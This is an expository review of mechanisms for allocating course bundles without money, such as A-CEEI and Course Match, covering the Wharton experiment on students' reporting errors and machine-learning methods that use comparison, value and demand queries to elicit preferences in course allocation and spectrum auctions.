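# Adaptive Comparison Questions and Learned Preference Models in Combinatorial Assignment

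## Allocating bundles and asking people what they want

Combinatorial assignment is the problem of allocating bundles of indivisible items to people when payments are not allowed. Course registration is the usual example. A business school has a fixed number of seats in each course, every student needs a schedule of several courses, and the school will not sell seats to whoever pays most. Hospitals face a similar problem when they assign shifts to nurses, as do airlines assigning flights to crews.

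A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reported preferences into an allocation. Economists have designed attractive mechanisms for allocating bundles, but in theory these require people to report their preferences over all possible bundles, and the number of bundles grows too fast with the number of items for anyone to do that. Schools therefore use short forms, which leave out some preferences. A newer approach keeps the form and adds questions like "do you prefer A or B?", using a learned model of each person's preferences to choose them.

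### Twenty-five courses

Take a student who can choose at most five courses from a list of 25. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, gave a list of that length to 132 MBA students at the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, in a laboratory experiment. The number of different five-course schedules is

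(25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21) / 120 = 53,130.

Timetable clashes rule some of these out, and schedules with fewer than five courses add about 15,000 more. Someone who spent ten seconds on each five-course schedule would need about six days without a break to read them all. Wharton's actual catalogue is much larger than 25 courses. It has more than 300 course sections a semester, according to the school's *Course Match User Manual* (2020), and Budish and Kessler think that a school like Wharton might have hundreds of millions of feasible schedules.

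Scoring courses one at a time would be far less work than scoring bundles, but it isn't enough when a course's value depends on what else the student takes, as it often does. In the manual's example, a student values Course A at 100 and Course B at 60. If the topics reinforce each other, the two together might be worth 200 to her, 40 more than the sum, which makes the courses complements. If the topics overlap, the two might be worth only 110 together, which makes them substitutes. Hudson and Sandholm, in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, define the terms the same way for auctions, with a bundle of complements worth more than the sum of its parts and a bundle of substitutes worth less.

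A utility function records all of this by assigning a number u(x) to every schedule x, with higher numbers for schedules the student likes better. The mechanism described below uses only the order of the numbers, so doubling all of them would not change the result.

### Feasible, efficient, and fair

Each course has a capacity, the number of students it can take. An allocation gives one schedule to every student. It is feasible if no course exceeds its capacity and every student may take her schedule, with no clashing times or missing prerequisites. A feasible allocation is efficient (or Pareto efficient) if no other feasible allocation would make some student better off without making another worse off. A student envies a classmate if she prefers the classmate's schedule to her own.

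An efficient allocation can still leave people with a lot of envy. *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2008) gives an example in which two people can take two objects each from a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. One person values them at 52, 40, 5 and 3. If the other person picks first and takes both diamonds, the allocation is efficient, since any change would hurt the person with the diamonds. But the first person is left with rocks worth 8 to her, while she values the other bundle at 92. She would still prefer that bundle to her own if either diamond were removed from it.

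Suppose the first person now gets the big diamond and the ugly rock, and the second person gets the small diamond and the pretty rock. The second person values her own bundle at 45 and the other at 55, so she still feels some envy. Without the big diamond, the other bundle would be worth only 3 to her, and she would no longer envy it. Budish calls this property "envy bounded by a single good". The standard has to be modest because no rule can remove envy altogether when two people want the same diamond.

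Economists call a mechanism in which each person in turn picks a whole bundle a dictatorship. It is attractive because nobody can gain by lying about what they want, a property known as strategyproofness. Budish reviews several theorems showing that, under mild extra conditions, dictatorships are the only mechanisms for this problem that are both strategyproof and efficient. A school that finds them too unfair must therefore give up some strategyproofness or efficiency.

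### Equal budgets of artificial money

Budish's proposal for what to give up is approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, or A-CEEI. It has four steps.

1. Each student reports her preferences over schedules.
2. Each student gets a budget of artificial money, nearly the same for everyone.
3. A computer searches for a price for each course, such that the seats students would buy at those prices roughly match the seats available.
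4. Each student receives the schedule she likes best among those she can afford.

Prices, charged in tokens rather than money, ration the seats. If too many students want a course, its price rises until some of them do better by spending their tokens elsewhere. Students never bid, and the prices are set only after all the preferences are in. In an example from the Wharton manual, a student called Lisa has 5,000 tokens. Her favourite section of a negotiations course is priced at 4,900, which would leave her only 100 for the rest of her schedule, so she receives a much cheaper section that she likes nearly as much.

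Artificial money differs from real money because leftover tokens are worthless. Budish illustrates this with a student, Alice, who values four courses at 700, 200, 50 and 50 and has a budget of 1,000 tokens. The courses are priced at 900, 250, 100 and 75. The best schedule she can afford is the first course plus either of the last two, which is worth 750 to her. An auction that treats tokens as real money would subtract each course's price from its value. Every result is negative (700 − 900 = −200 for the first course), so Alice would get no courses and keep 1,000 useless tokens. Several well-known schools ran course auctions with this error.

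If the prices clear the market exactly and no student is indifferent between two schedules, the allocation is efficient, meaning that no reshuffle can help some students without hurting others. Any student who gained from a reshuffle would have to get a schedule she could not afford, or she would have chosen it already. A reshuffle that helped some students and hurt none would therefore raise the total cost of the schedules. But the total cannot rise, because students already hold every seat that has a positive price.

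Equal budgets make the allocation fair. If two students have the same budget, each can afford the other's schedule, so neither has reason for envy. If one has slightly more, the other may envy her but could afford her schedule without its most expensive course, so envy is again bounded by a single good.

Budgets are slightly unequal so that prices can break ties, as Budish and Kessler explain in a footnote. If two students both badly want the last seat in a course and each has 5,000 tokens, both can buy it at any price up to 5,000, and neither can at a higher price. If one of them has 5,001, a price of 5,001 lets only that student buy the seat. At Wharton, the random top-ups that break such ties are small. In *Course Match*, Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) put the largest at 80 tokens on a base of 5,000, for a class of 800 second-year students.

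The other approximation concerns the seats. For a course with a positive price, the clearing error is the number of students who would buy it minus its capacity. For a course with a price of zero, only overfilling counts, since empty seats that nobody wants are not a failure. The error for the whole market is the square root of the sum of the squared course errors. Budish proved that some set of prices always keeps this error at or below √(2kM)/2, where k is the most courses a student may take and M is the number of courses. The bound does not depend on the number of students. With five courses per student and 50 courses on offer, roughly the situation at Harvard Business School, it is about 11. That could mean 11 seats too many in one course, or three in each of 13 courses, out of some 4,500 seats. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives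 for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, report that a variant of their algorithm, already in commercial use, finds prices with no clearing error on real course allocation problems. If some error remains, later stages of the practical mechanism deal with overfull courses.

A-CEEI is not quite strategyproof, because a student's report could in principle shift the prices in her favour. In a large school, one report hardly moves the prices, so she does best by reporting her true preferences and letting the computer use them to choose her bundle. Economists call this weaker property strategyproofness in the large.

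### Three ways to ask

All of this depends on the first step, in which the theory assumes that each student reports a complete ranking of her permissible schedules. No one will rank 53,130 schedules, so a mechanism has to work from partial information about the ranking. There are three common ways to ask students for it.

A comparison query presents two bundles and asks which one the person prefers. Budish and Kessler showed their subjects two schedules on a screen and asked, "Do you prefer Schedule A or Schedule B?" Hudson and Sandholm call this an order query and point out that a person may easily see that one bundle is better than another but find it laborious to assign a number to either.

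A value query asks for that number, as in "What is your value for a schedule of Negotiations, Venture Capital and Real Estate?" Unlike a bidder in an auction, who can answer in money, a student has no such unit and must make up a scale.

In a demand query, a person sees prices and says what they would choose. Blumrosen and Nisan (2005), in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*, define it for auctions, where the bidder sees a price for each item and names the bundle with the largest value minus price. With artificial money, the person instead names the bundle they most prefer within their budget, as in Alice's example. The question might be "You have 5,000 tokens and these are the prices. Which schedule would you buy?"

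### The Course Match form

Course Match, the practical version of A-CEEI, relies on a fixed form. Economists call such a form a reporting language because it determines what a person can express. Wharton introduced Course Match in the autumn of 2013, and Columbia Business School also uses it (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*).

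The form has two kinds of entry. For each course the student can enter a base value, a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 means that she does not want the course. For each pair of courses she can enter an adjustment from −200 to 200, which counts only if she gets both. The value of a schedule is the sum of its base values plus the adjustments for every pair in it:

value of x = Σ (base values of the courses in x) + Σ (adjustments for the pairs in x).

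Wharton weights the entries by credit units, so a half-credit course with a base value of 100 adds only 50. The weights make no difference for full-credit courses.

Suppose a student enters 100 for Course A, 60 for B, 80 for C, 50 for D and 30 for E. She adds 40 for the pair A and B, which go well together, and −50 for C and D, which cover much of the same ground. The schedule of all five courses is worth

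100 + 60 + 80 + 50 + 30 + 40 − 50 = 310.

If she swaps D for a course F that she scored at 45, the overlap disappears and the total rises to 355, even though she scored F lower than D. The form handles such cases well and produces a ranking of every schedule from a few entries.

The form cannot handle three courses that matter only as a set. Suppose A, C and E together complete a specialisation worth an extra 90 to her, while any two of them without the third earn no bonus. The form has no box for the trio, so she could instead enter 30 for each of the three pairs. A schedule with all three courses would then get the correct bonus of 90, but a schedule with just A and C would wrongly get 30. To value the pairs correctly, she has to leave all three adjustments at zero, and then the form omits the bonus of 90. No other entries help, because the correct values for single courses and pairs already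 determine what the form computes for the trio.

The designers knew about this gap. Budish, Cachon and colleagues discussed adjustments for three or more courses and rejected them as not worth the added complexity. With 25 courses, the form already has 25 base values and 300 possible pair adjustments. Budish and Kessler observe that adjustments for sets of any size would let students express any ranking. But for sets of up to five courses, the form would need 68,405 boxes, one for every possible schedule with at least one course, so the student would again have to consider every schedule separately.

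Other schools use even simpler interfaces. Columbia Business School's *Course Match Course Selection Guide* has students drag courses into four buckets, from "Favorite" down to "Acceptable". With interfaces like this, a hand-tuned formula converts the ratings into utilities. Wharton still uses the numerical form, and on its *Course Match* page for the autumn 2026 semester it tells students to give a pair of courses a negative value if they don't want both.

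### Correcting the form with comparisons

Some errors arise because the form cannot express every preference. The laboratory experiment showed that students also leave boxes empty or enter numbers that do not match their preferences. A longer form might fix the first problem but would very likely make the second worse. Comparing two schedules at a time is easier for students, but ranking thousands of schedules that way would take far more answers than any student would give.

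*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) combines the two in a mechanism called Machine Learning-powered Course Match (MLCM). Every student still fills in the same form. MLCM then trains a separate model on each student's entries to predict her utility for any schedule. Next it shows her two schedules and asks which she prefers. It updates the model with her answer, which may change how the model ranks many other schedules, and uses the updated model to choose the next pair. When the questions end, MLCM computes prices and schedules as Course Match does, but uses the model's predictions instead of the form's sums.

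The form is meant to give a rough picture of all of a student's preferences, and a few well-chosen comparisons are meant to correct that picture for the schedules that the student would like and that fit the student's budget. So far, the evidence that this works comes from simulations that Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues calibrated to the Wharton laboratory experiment, not from students registering for real courses.

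MLCM keeps the form and adds optional comparison questions. A student can answer as many as she likes, and if she answers none, the mechanism uses only her form entries, as Course Match would.

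## What people get wrong on a fixed preference form

To find out whether a form captures someone's preferences, a researcher has to learn those preferences in some other way. In most laboratory experiments on markets, the experimenter avoids this problem by assigning the preferences, telling a subject that a certain bundle is worth $25 to her and paying her $25 if she gets it. Budish and Kessler rejected that method because their subjects would only have copied the assigned numbers onto a form, skipping the hard part, which is turning one's own likes and dislikes into numbers. So they asked real students about real courses, and checked each student's form against her direct choices between pairs of schedules.

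### The Wharton experiment

The 132 MBA students came to a Wharton computer lab in eight sessions in late 2011. They chose from 25 course sections in the following spring's catalogue, selected to favour popular ones, and each section had three to five seats for a session of about 16 students. Students were asked to imagine that this was their last semester, so that leftover points would be worthless, and to build the best five-course schedule they could.

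Each student did this twice, starting from scratch each time. Half the sessions began with A-CEEI, and half began with the bidding points auction, which Wharton used at the time. In the auction, students divided 5,000 points among bids for courses. If a course had five seats, the five highest bidders got them and each paid the sixth-highest bid. Students could then buy and sell seats in three more rounds. The real auction had nine rounds but otherwise worked in much the same way, and everyone in the lab had used it before.

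For A-CEEI, students had ten minutes to fill in an early version of the Course Match form, with values from 1 to 100 for courses and adjustments for pairs. The instructions recommended giving at least 12 courses a positive value. A button showed each student the ten schedules with the highest totals based on her entries so far, so she could find and correct mistakes. Students were also told to report their preferences truthfully, because Budish and Kessler wanted to test whether people could describe their preferences, not whether they would try to game the system.

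Each student then answered up to 19 comparison questions. In each one, she saw two schedules and picked the one she preferred, saying whether she preferred it strongly, slightly or somewhere in between. The first question compared her A-CEEI schedule with her auction schedule, and the last repeated it with the two sides swapped. Up to 12 questions asked whether she preferred a classmate's schedule to her own, six for each mechanism. The others compared her A-CEEI schedule with those she would have received on a budget 10% or 30% larger or smaller.

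Budish and Kessler took these answers as the students' true preferences. They counted a contradiction whenever a student chose one schedule but her form gave the other a higher total.

### How often the form and the student disagreed

On average, students gave a positive value to 12.45 of the 25 courses. They entered a mean of 1.08 pair adjustments out of 300 possible pairs, and the median student entered none.

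The form agreed with the student's choice in 84.41% of 1,661 comparisons and contradicted it in the other 15.59%. Random guessing would have agreed half the time. When students said they strongly preferred one schedule, agreement rose to 92.11%.

Most contradictions were fairly small. In the median case, the rejected schedule scored 38 points higher on the form, or about 13% of that schedule's total. A student might choose a schedule that totaled 250 points on her form over one that totaled 288. Gaps of more than 100 points, the most a single course can be worth, occurred in only 2.41% of comparisons.

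But 75.4% of students made at least one error. About 16% of comparisons contradicted the student's reported preferences, though Soumalias and colleagues, in making the case for MLCM, describe this figure as the share of students in the experiment who would have preferred another schedule. A contradiction also doesn't mean that the student received the wrong schedule, since she may not have been able to afford the one she preferred.

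### What the mistakes cost

Budish and Kessler compared the two mechanisms twice, first using the students' choices between schedules and then using the totals from their forms.

| | Students' own choices | Form totals |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the A-CEEI schedule | 56 | 79 |
| Preferred the auction schedule | 42 | 35 |
| Received the same schedule from both | 17 | 17 |
| No clear preference | 17 | 1 |
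| Envied fewer schedules under A-CEEI | 40 | 35 |
| Envied fewer schedules under the auction | 23 | 4 |
| Envied none under either | 65 | 93 |
| Envied equally many under both | 4 | 0 |

By the students' own choices, A-CEEI won narrowly, 56 to 42. If the mechanisms were equally good, chance would give A-CEEI a lead at least this large about 9% of the time. Budish and Kessler used a one-sided test, which counts only leads in A-CEEI's favour, and they acknowledge that a two-sided test would double the figure and make the result insignificant. The result looks stronger by session, since A-CEEI led in six of the eight sessions and tied in the other two (p = 0.016).

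For envy, by contrast, the result was clearer for individual students (p = 0.022) than for sessions. Students had less envy under A-CEEI in five sessions and under the auction in one, with two ties (p = 0.109).

If the form totals were correct, A-CEEI would have won easily on both counts. Budish and Kessler use the gap between the two columns to measure how much the reporting mistakes hurt A-CEEI's results, and they treat the form totals as an upper limit on what better reporting could achieve. That limit is probably too high, because A-CEEI gives each student the affordable schedule with the highest form total and so tends to pick schedules containing courses the student overrated. The auction doesn't use the form, so its totals aren't inflated in this way. With perfect reporting, A-CEEI's lead would therefore probably fall between the leads shown in the two columns.

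Even so, students in the experiment reported their preferences well enough for the new mechanism to do at least as well as the old one, which answered Wharton's question. The new mechanism clearly had room to improve.

### Blanks, wrong numbers and missing boxes

A form can misrepresent a student's preferences when she leaves a box empty, enters a number that doesn't match what she wants, or wants something the form has no box for.

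**Omitted entries.** Course Match counts a blank as zero, so it treats a course that a student forgot or didn't bother to score the same as one she doesn't want. Soumalias and colleagues take the blanks, and how rarely students entered adjustments, as signs that students struggle with the form. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The instructions recommended at least 12 values, and the median student entered exactly 12. Some of the blanks were surely for courses that students didn't want or had already taken.

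Missing adjustments are also ambiguous, because a student who enters none may have left out several strong preferences about pairs or may not have any. Budish and Kessler could check only the adjustments that students did make, which affected 87 comparisons. Contradictions were slightly less common in those comparisons than in the rest, though the difference could easily be due to chance. So there is no sign that the students who made adjustments made them badly.

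**Inaccurate entries.** The clearest pattern in the experiment involved the difference between ordinal and cardinal information. Ordinal information is an order, such as "I like Negotiations more than Real Estate", and cardinal information also includes how much more the person likes it.

Sometimes a student's ranking of individual courses is enough to rank two schedules. Suppose one schedule contains her 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 9th favourite courses and another contains her 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th. If the numbers she enters put the courses in the right order and there are no adjustments, the first schedule always has the higher total.

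Now suppose that Schedule A contains her 1st, 2nd, 8th, 9th and 10th favourites, and Schedule B contains her 3rd to 7th. If her values for the ten courses fall evenly from 100 to 10, then

A = 100 + 90 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 250, and B = 80 + 70 + 60 + 50 + 40 = 300.

Another student might rank the ten courses in the same order but care much more about the top two, with values of 100, 95, 50, 45, 40, 35, 30, 25, 20 and 15. For her,

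A = 100 + 95 + 25 + 20 + 15 = 255, and B = 50 + 45 + 40 + 35 + 30 = 200.

The two students rank the courses in the same order but disagree about the schedules. To report such preferences accurately, a student must judge how much she prefers one course to another, not just which one she prefers.

Budish and Kessler found that 369 of the 1,574 comparisons without adjustments depended on cardinal information. Roughly one in three of these produced a contradiction, against roughly one in ten where ordinal information was enough, a difference of 21 percentage points. The 369 comparisons accounted for about half of the contradictions.

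Part of the difference arises because comparisons that depend on the numbers also tend to be close calls. After Budish and Kessler adjusted for the gap between the two form totals, a large difference of 15 points remained. Students with above-median grades had slightly fewer contradictions, so effort or skill with numbers may play some part.

This finding is a good argument for comparison queries, since A-CEEI needs only the order of a student's schedules. If the second student says she prefers Schedule A to Schedule B, she reveals that her top two courses matter a great deal to her without putting a number on anything. Ranking the courses alone would not reveal this.

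**The form cannot express some preferences.** The bonus for completing a set of three courses was one example. Others concern the weekly schedule. Wharton's committee told Budish and Kessler that some students care a lot about having a class every day from Monday to Thursday, or about having no more than one 90-minute gap in a day. The form had no entry for either.

If these preferences matter, students should sometimes choose a schedule with a convenient week even though its total on the form is lower. Contradictions were 6 percentage points more likely when only the lower-scoring schedule had one of these features, but the evidence is borderline. When Budish and Kessler tested the two features separately, having classes on every day made a contradiction about 15 percentage points more likely. That effect is clear, but it is based on just 15 contradictions. Avoiding long gaps made a difference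 of about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

Budish and Kessler could test only the features that the committee had suggested. With around 50,000 possible schedules, 19 answers per student are far too few to discover unexpected features, so the experiment doesn't show how much this fault matters overall. The form also makes some preferences tedious to enter. A student who wants at most one of five similar courses needs ten adjustments to say so.

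### How far to trust the comparisons

The students' choices did not affect their real schedules, because Wharton would not let the researchers award real course places in an experiment. Students therefore had less reason to concentrate than during actual registration. Two students in each session won $250, but the winners were chosen at random.

Budish and Kessler reply that carelessness would work against their conclusion. If some students answered at random, their answers would pull the agreement between forms and choices towards 50% and hide any difference between the mechanisms. Students who made only some effort would probably do worse with A-CEEI, which was new to them, than with the familiar auction. The true accuracy of the form and the true advantage of A-CEEI should therefore be at least as large as measured.

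This is a sound defence of the claim that students reported "accurately enough". It doesn't support the claim that matters for MLCM, that students make a lot of mistakes, because carelessness would exaggerate the mistakes. The ten-minute limit probably exaggerated them too, whereas Wharton's *Course Match* page says students could enter and revise their preferences for autumn 2026 from 1 April to 13 August. The simulations of MLCM copy the error rates from the lab, so they may assume less accurate forms than real students submit.

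The other weak point is the assumption that students' comparisons show their true preferences. Budish and Kessler argue, plausibly, that choosing between two schedules is a simple task, but their data include a small test of whether students answer consistently. Of the 115 students who received different schedules from the two mechanisms, 17 (about 15%) gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question again with the sides swapped. That is close to the rate at which the form contradicted students' comparisons. Some of the 17 may have liked the two schedules equally, since the screen had no option for a tie. If all the inconsistencies were errors, and each answer was equally likely to be wrong, the error rate would be about 8% per answer. A fair share of the contradictions could then come from mistakes in the comparisons rather than in the form.

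One of the researchers, Budish, also has a financial interest in the mechanism. Wharton paid for the software and in 2017 moved it into a new company, Cognomos. The paper discloses that Budish became a director of the company and owns part of it. Cognomos did not exist when the experiment took place, and Wharton had no right to review the paper before publication. The paper also found that mistakes did real harm, which does not obviously help sell the product. Still, the main evidence that the form works well enough comes from people who helped build the system.

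### After Wharton switched

Wharton chose A-CEEI in the spring of 2012 and kept the form from the experiment largely unchanged, but the results affected how the school introduced it. Wharton gave students extensive training, much of it on how to think about the sizes of values, and let them see many more than their top ten schedules. The longer list helps students who like mostly popular courses, because they probably can't afford any of their ten favourites.

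The school's annual survey included questions about the auction in its last year, 2013, and about Course Match in its first, 2014. Budish and colleagues report the share of students who gave one of the top two scores on a seven-point scale:

| | Auction, 2013 | Course Match, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The system is effective | 24% | 53% |
| Satisfied with own schedule | 45% | 64% |
| Allocates classes fairly | 28% | 65% |

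These are large gains, and they come from students registering for real courses. But 2013 was an unusually bad year for the auction. Its effectiveness score was 43% in 2010 and 2011, then fell to 34% and 24%, so Course Match scored about 10 points higher than the auction did in its better years. The other two questions were new in 2013, so they have no earlier figures.

Budish and colleagues take the survey scores as indirect evidence that students could use the form, since students who had badly misreported their preferences would probably be less happy with their schedules. They also say they have no direct evidence of the form's quality. The survey can't separate the form's effect from the effects of everything else that changed that year, and a student who forgot to score a course would not know what schedule she had missed.

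### Ranking courses in priority groups

Columbia Business School replaces the numbers with four groups, called Favorite, Great, Good and Acceptable. Only one course can be the Favorite, and the order within each of the other groups also counts. Students can add a rule to take only one, two or three courses from a list, and the system then shows them the eight best schedules they could receive. In its current *Course Match Overview*, the school still tells students to rank their classes. The University of Toronto describes the same four groups in *A Guide to Using Course Match* and advises students to express large differences in preference through the groups and small ones through the order within a group.

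The formula that turns the ranking into numbers gives each course a higher value than every course below it. Ranking spares students the task they found hardest in the Wharton experiment, but someone still has to choose how far apart the values are. If the two students in the example above put their ten courses into the same groups in the same order, they would get identical values, and the system would rank Schedules A and B wrongly for one of them. The second student could avoid this by moving everything except her top two courses down to Acceptable. But neither student could report that two courses are worth more together.

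Soumalias and colleagues say that MLCM would work unchanged with this form, and they expect it to help even more because students can express less on the form. That is a reasonable guess, but students may also make fewer wrong entries when they have less to fill in. When they tested MLCM, no data existed on the mistakes students make with priority groups, so they simulated only the numerical form.

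## Choosing between comparison, value and demand questions

The Wharton students had trouble with numbers, which is a reason to ask for comparisons. But the mechanism must also be able to compute its result from the answers, and in an ordinary auction comparisons alone are never enough for that. Most research on letting a learned model choose the questions comes from auctions, so most of it uses value and demand queries.

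### Using comparisons to save on values

Hudson and Sandholm studied auctions in which a program queries bidders until it can prove which allocation has the highest total value. For each bidder, the program keeps a network with one node per bundle, and each node holds a lower and an upper bound on the bidder's value for that bundle. An arrow between two nodes means one bundle is worth at least as much to the bidder as the other. Some arrows exist from the start, because a bidder who can throw away unwanted items never values a bundle less than a part of it.

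Suppose a bidder values {A, B, C} at 100 and {A, B} at 70. This tells us only that {B, C} is worth between 0 and 100 to her. A value query would replace that range with a number, while a comparison query would show which of two bundles she prefers. If she prefers {B, C} to {A, B}, the lower bound for {B, C} rises to 70, and if she prefers {A, B}, the upper bound falls to 70. The program can stop once the lower bounds for one allocation add up to at least as much as the upper bounds for any other, so narrowing a range is sometimes enough.

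Hudson and Sandholm mixed comparisons with value queries so that bidders would have to give fewer exact values. This reduces bidders' total effort only if the comparisons take less effort than the value queries they replace. A comparison also helps only when there is already a useful bound on the value of one of the two bundles, and in this design the useful bounds come from value queries.

### Why an auction cannot run on comparisons alone

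This example has two bidders and two items, A and B. The last column shows bidder 1's values divided by ten.

| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 1, divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 140 | 110 | 14 |
| A alone | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| B alone | 40 | 50 | 4 |

With the original values, the best allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total of 150. With the smaller values, that allocation is worth 60, and the auctioneer should give both items to bidder 2 for a total of 110. In either case, bidder 1 prefers both items to A, A to B, and B to nothing, so she answers every comparison the same way. No number of comparisons can show which column is correct, because each one ranks two bundles for the same bidder, while the auctioneer has to add up the values of different bidders.

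No bidder can say which of two whole allocations has the larger total value, since each bidder knows only her own values. *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations* (2026) mentions research on optimisation problems in which an oracle says which of two complete solutions has the larger total weight. Such an oracle would solve the problem, but auctions use money instead. If one bidder would pay $100 for an item and another would pay $60, the auctioneer can compare the two amounts.

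A-CEEI avoids the problem because it never computes a total. Suppose the two bidders are students, and A and B are courses with one seat each. Student 1 has a budget of 101 tokens and student 2 has 100. A costs 101 tokens and B costs 50. Student 1 can afford either course but not both, so she takes A, which she prefers. Student 2 cannot afford A, so she takes B. The market clears, and the result is the same whichever column describes student 1, because only the order of her values matters.

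If the smaller values are correct, A-CEEI has chosen an allocation with a total value of 60 when 110 was possible. The allocation still meets A-CEEI's own standard, since neither student could do better without the other doing worse. But a school that wanted the largest possible total would need to know that 50 points from one student mean as much as 50 points from another, and no comparison query can establish that. Other mechanisms without money also need only each person's ranking of bundles, including a 2025 relative of A-CEEI described in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*.

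### Learning from value queries

*Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Brero, Lubin and Seuken, 2021) traces the use of learning algorithms in this area to two 2004 papers, one by Lahaie and Parkes and one by Blum and colleagues. Both drew on query learning, the study of how a program can identify an unknown function by asking questions about it. In one standard type of question, the program asks for the function's value at a single point, which corresponds to a value query. In another, it presents a complete guess at the function and asks for a counterexample.

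Lahaie and Parkes used demand queries to look for errors in a program's guesses about bidders' preferences. The program computes an allocation and prices that would be right if its current guesses were true, then offers each bidder her bundle at those prices. A bidder who prefers another bundle at those prices shows that the guess about her is wrong. If everyone accepts, the allocation is optimal and the questions can stop, even if the guesses are still wrong about other bundles. Blum and colleagues also separated finding the best allocation from learning each bidder's full preferences. This work was theoretical, with no simulated auctions or efficiency figures, and it kept the number of questions manageable by assuming that preferences had a fairly simple form.

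Brero and colleagues dropped that assumption, so their mechanism, the machine learning-powered combinatorial auction (MLCA), is not guaranteed to find the best allocation. It works as follows.

1. Each bidder reports her values for some randomly chosen bundles, 50 or 60 of them in the tests.
2. A program fits a separate learned preference model to each bidder's reports.
3. The program finds the allocation with the highest total predicted value.
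4. Each bidder reports her value for the bundle she would get in that allocation, or for a different bundle if she has already valued that one. The program then returns to step 2.
5. When the limit on questions is reached, the auction picks the best allocation it can make from the reported values.

Some rounds leave out one bidder, to collect the information that the auction needs for calculating payments.

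The models predict the values that bidders have not reported. If a bidder values A at 1 and A with B at 10, a model that adds up item values predicts 9 for B alone. The model that performed best within the available computing time also allowed for interactions between pairs of items, so it could represent much the same preferences as the Course Match form.

In step 3, the program considers all the bidders together. If it asked each bidder about the bundle she seemed to like best, several of these bundles would probably contain the same items, and the answers could not be combined into an allocation. Asking about bundles from a single allocation avoids this, but choosing that allocation requires adding up values across bidders.

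Errors in the model also matter more in MLCM than in MLCA, because MLCM uses predictions to choose students' schedules. A student may receive a schedule that never appeared in any of her questions. MLCA uses predictions only to choose the questions, so a bidder can win only a bundle that she has valued herself.

### How well value queries worked

The tests used simulated spectrum auctions, in which telecoms companies bid for radio licences. Four standard test domains recur in this research:

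- GSVM has 18 licences and seven bidders, and only pairs of licences interact.
- LSVM has 18 licences and six bidders, who want clusters of neighbouring licences.
- SRVM has 29 licences of just three kinds and seven bidders.
- MRVM has 98 licences and ten bidders. It imitates a large Canadian auction and is the most realistic of the four.

In these papers, efficiency means the total value of the allocation as a percentage of the highest possible total. The term has a different meaning in course allocation.

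MLCA reached 100% in GSVM with 100 questions per bidder. With 500, it reached 99.6% in LSVM and 96.4% in MRVM. Brero and colleagues did not test SRVM. They compared MLCA with the combinatorial clock auction (CCA), which many governments have used to sell spectrum. In a CCA, prices rise each round on items that too many bidders want, and bidders can then submit extra bids on bundles they choose. Under the most generous assumption about those extra bids, the CCA reached 100% in GSVM, 99.9% in LSVM and 94.2% in MRVM. MLCA did better only in MRVM, the largest domain, where 500 extra bids cover only a small fraction of the bundles a bidder might want.

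### Learning from demand queries

Real spectrum auctions mostly use demand queries, which ask bidders what they would buy at stated prices. In *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction*, Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues (2023) argue that value queries are impractical because they are too hard for bidders. Their mechanism, ML-CCA, needs only demand queries. It starts with 20 to 50 rounds of rising prices, as in an ordinary combinatorial clock auction (CCA), then repeats three steps for up to 100 rounds in total.

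1. A program trains a model of each bidder to reproduce the choices she has made so far.
2. It searches for prices at which the models predict that demand will match supply, raising the price of any item that too many bidders would want and lowering the price of any item that too few would.
3. The bidders say what they would buy at those prices. If demand really does match supply, the auction ends.

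The training in step 1 doesn't need reported values. Suppose a bidder chose bundle A at given prices, but the model predicts that she would gain 20 from A and 30 from B. The error is 10, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. One demand answer is in effect many comparisons, because the bidder prefers the chosen bundle to every other bundle at the stated prices.

With no extra bids after the last round, ML-CCA reached 98.2% in GSVM, against 90.4% for the CCA, and 91.6% in LSVM, against 82.6%. Its lead in MRVM was much smaller, at 93.0% to 92.4%, and in SRVM both reached about 99.6%. Later papers use similar methods in other work. *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* (2025) uses learned models to update prices in a local energy exchange, and *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to choose the prices.

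Demand queries have a blind spot that no choice of prices can remove. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2025), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, illustrate it with ten identical items and two bidders. Bidder 1 wants just one item and values it at 100. Bidder 2 values x items at 9x + x²/25, so each additional item is worth slightly more to her than the one before. The best allocation gives her nine items and bidder 1 the other, for a total of

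100 + (9 × 9) + (81 / 25) = 184.24.

But bidder 2 never asks for nine. All ten are worth 94 to her, so she takes all ten at any price below 9.40 each and none at any higher price. The auctioneer's best option is then to sell only to bidder 1, which gives a total value of 100, or 54.3% of the maximum. A single value query about nine items would be enough to find the best allocation.

The blind spot comes from the trade-off between items and money, so this example does not apply to artificial money. If bidder 2 has a budget of 90 tokens that are worthless afterwards, and each item is priced at 10 tokens, she will take nine items.

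### Combining demand and value queries

*Prices, Bids, Values* introduces the Machine Learning-powered Hybrid Combinatorial Auction (MLHCA), in which bidders answer demand queries first and value queries later. In the tests, each bidder answered 40 demand queries, with prices chosen as in ML-CCA, then up to 60 value queries, with bundles chosen as in MLCA. MLHCA trained a single model of each bidder on all of her answers.

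Switching from demand queries to value queries needs care, because a demand answer shows only that a bundle is worth at least its price. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 400 and B at 2, and gains nothing extra from having both. Bidder 2 wants only A and values it at 1.1. Bidder 1 chose A at a price of 1.2, so the auction correctly gives it to her but counts it as worth only 1.2. Two value queries then show that B is worth 2 to bidder 1 and A is worth 1.1 to bidder 2. Giving B to bidder 1 and A to bidder 2 is worth 3.1, which is more than 1.2, so the auction switches to that allocation and the true total value drops from 400 to 3.1.

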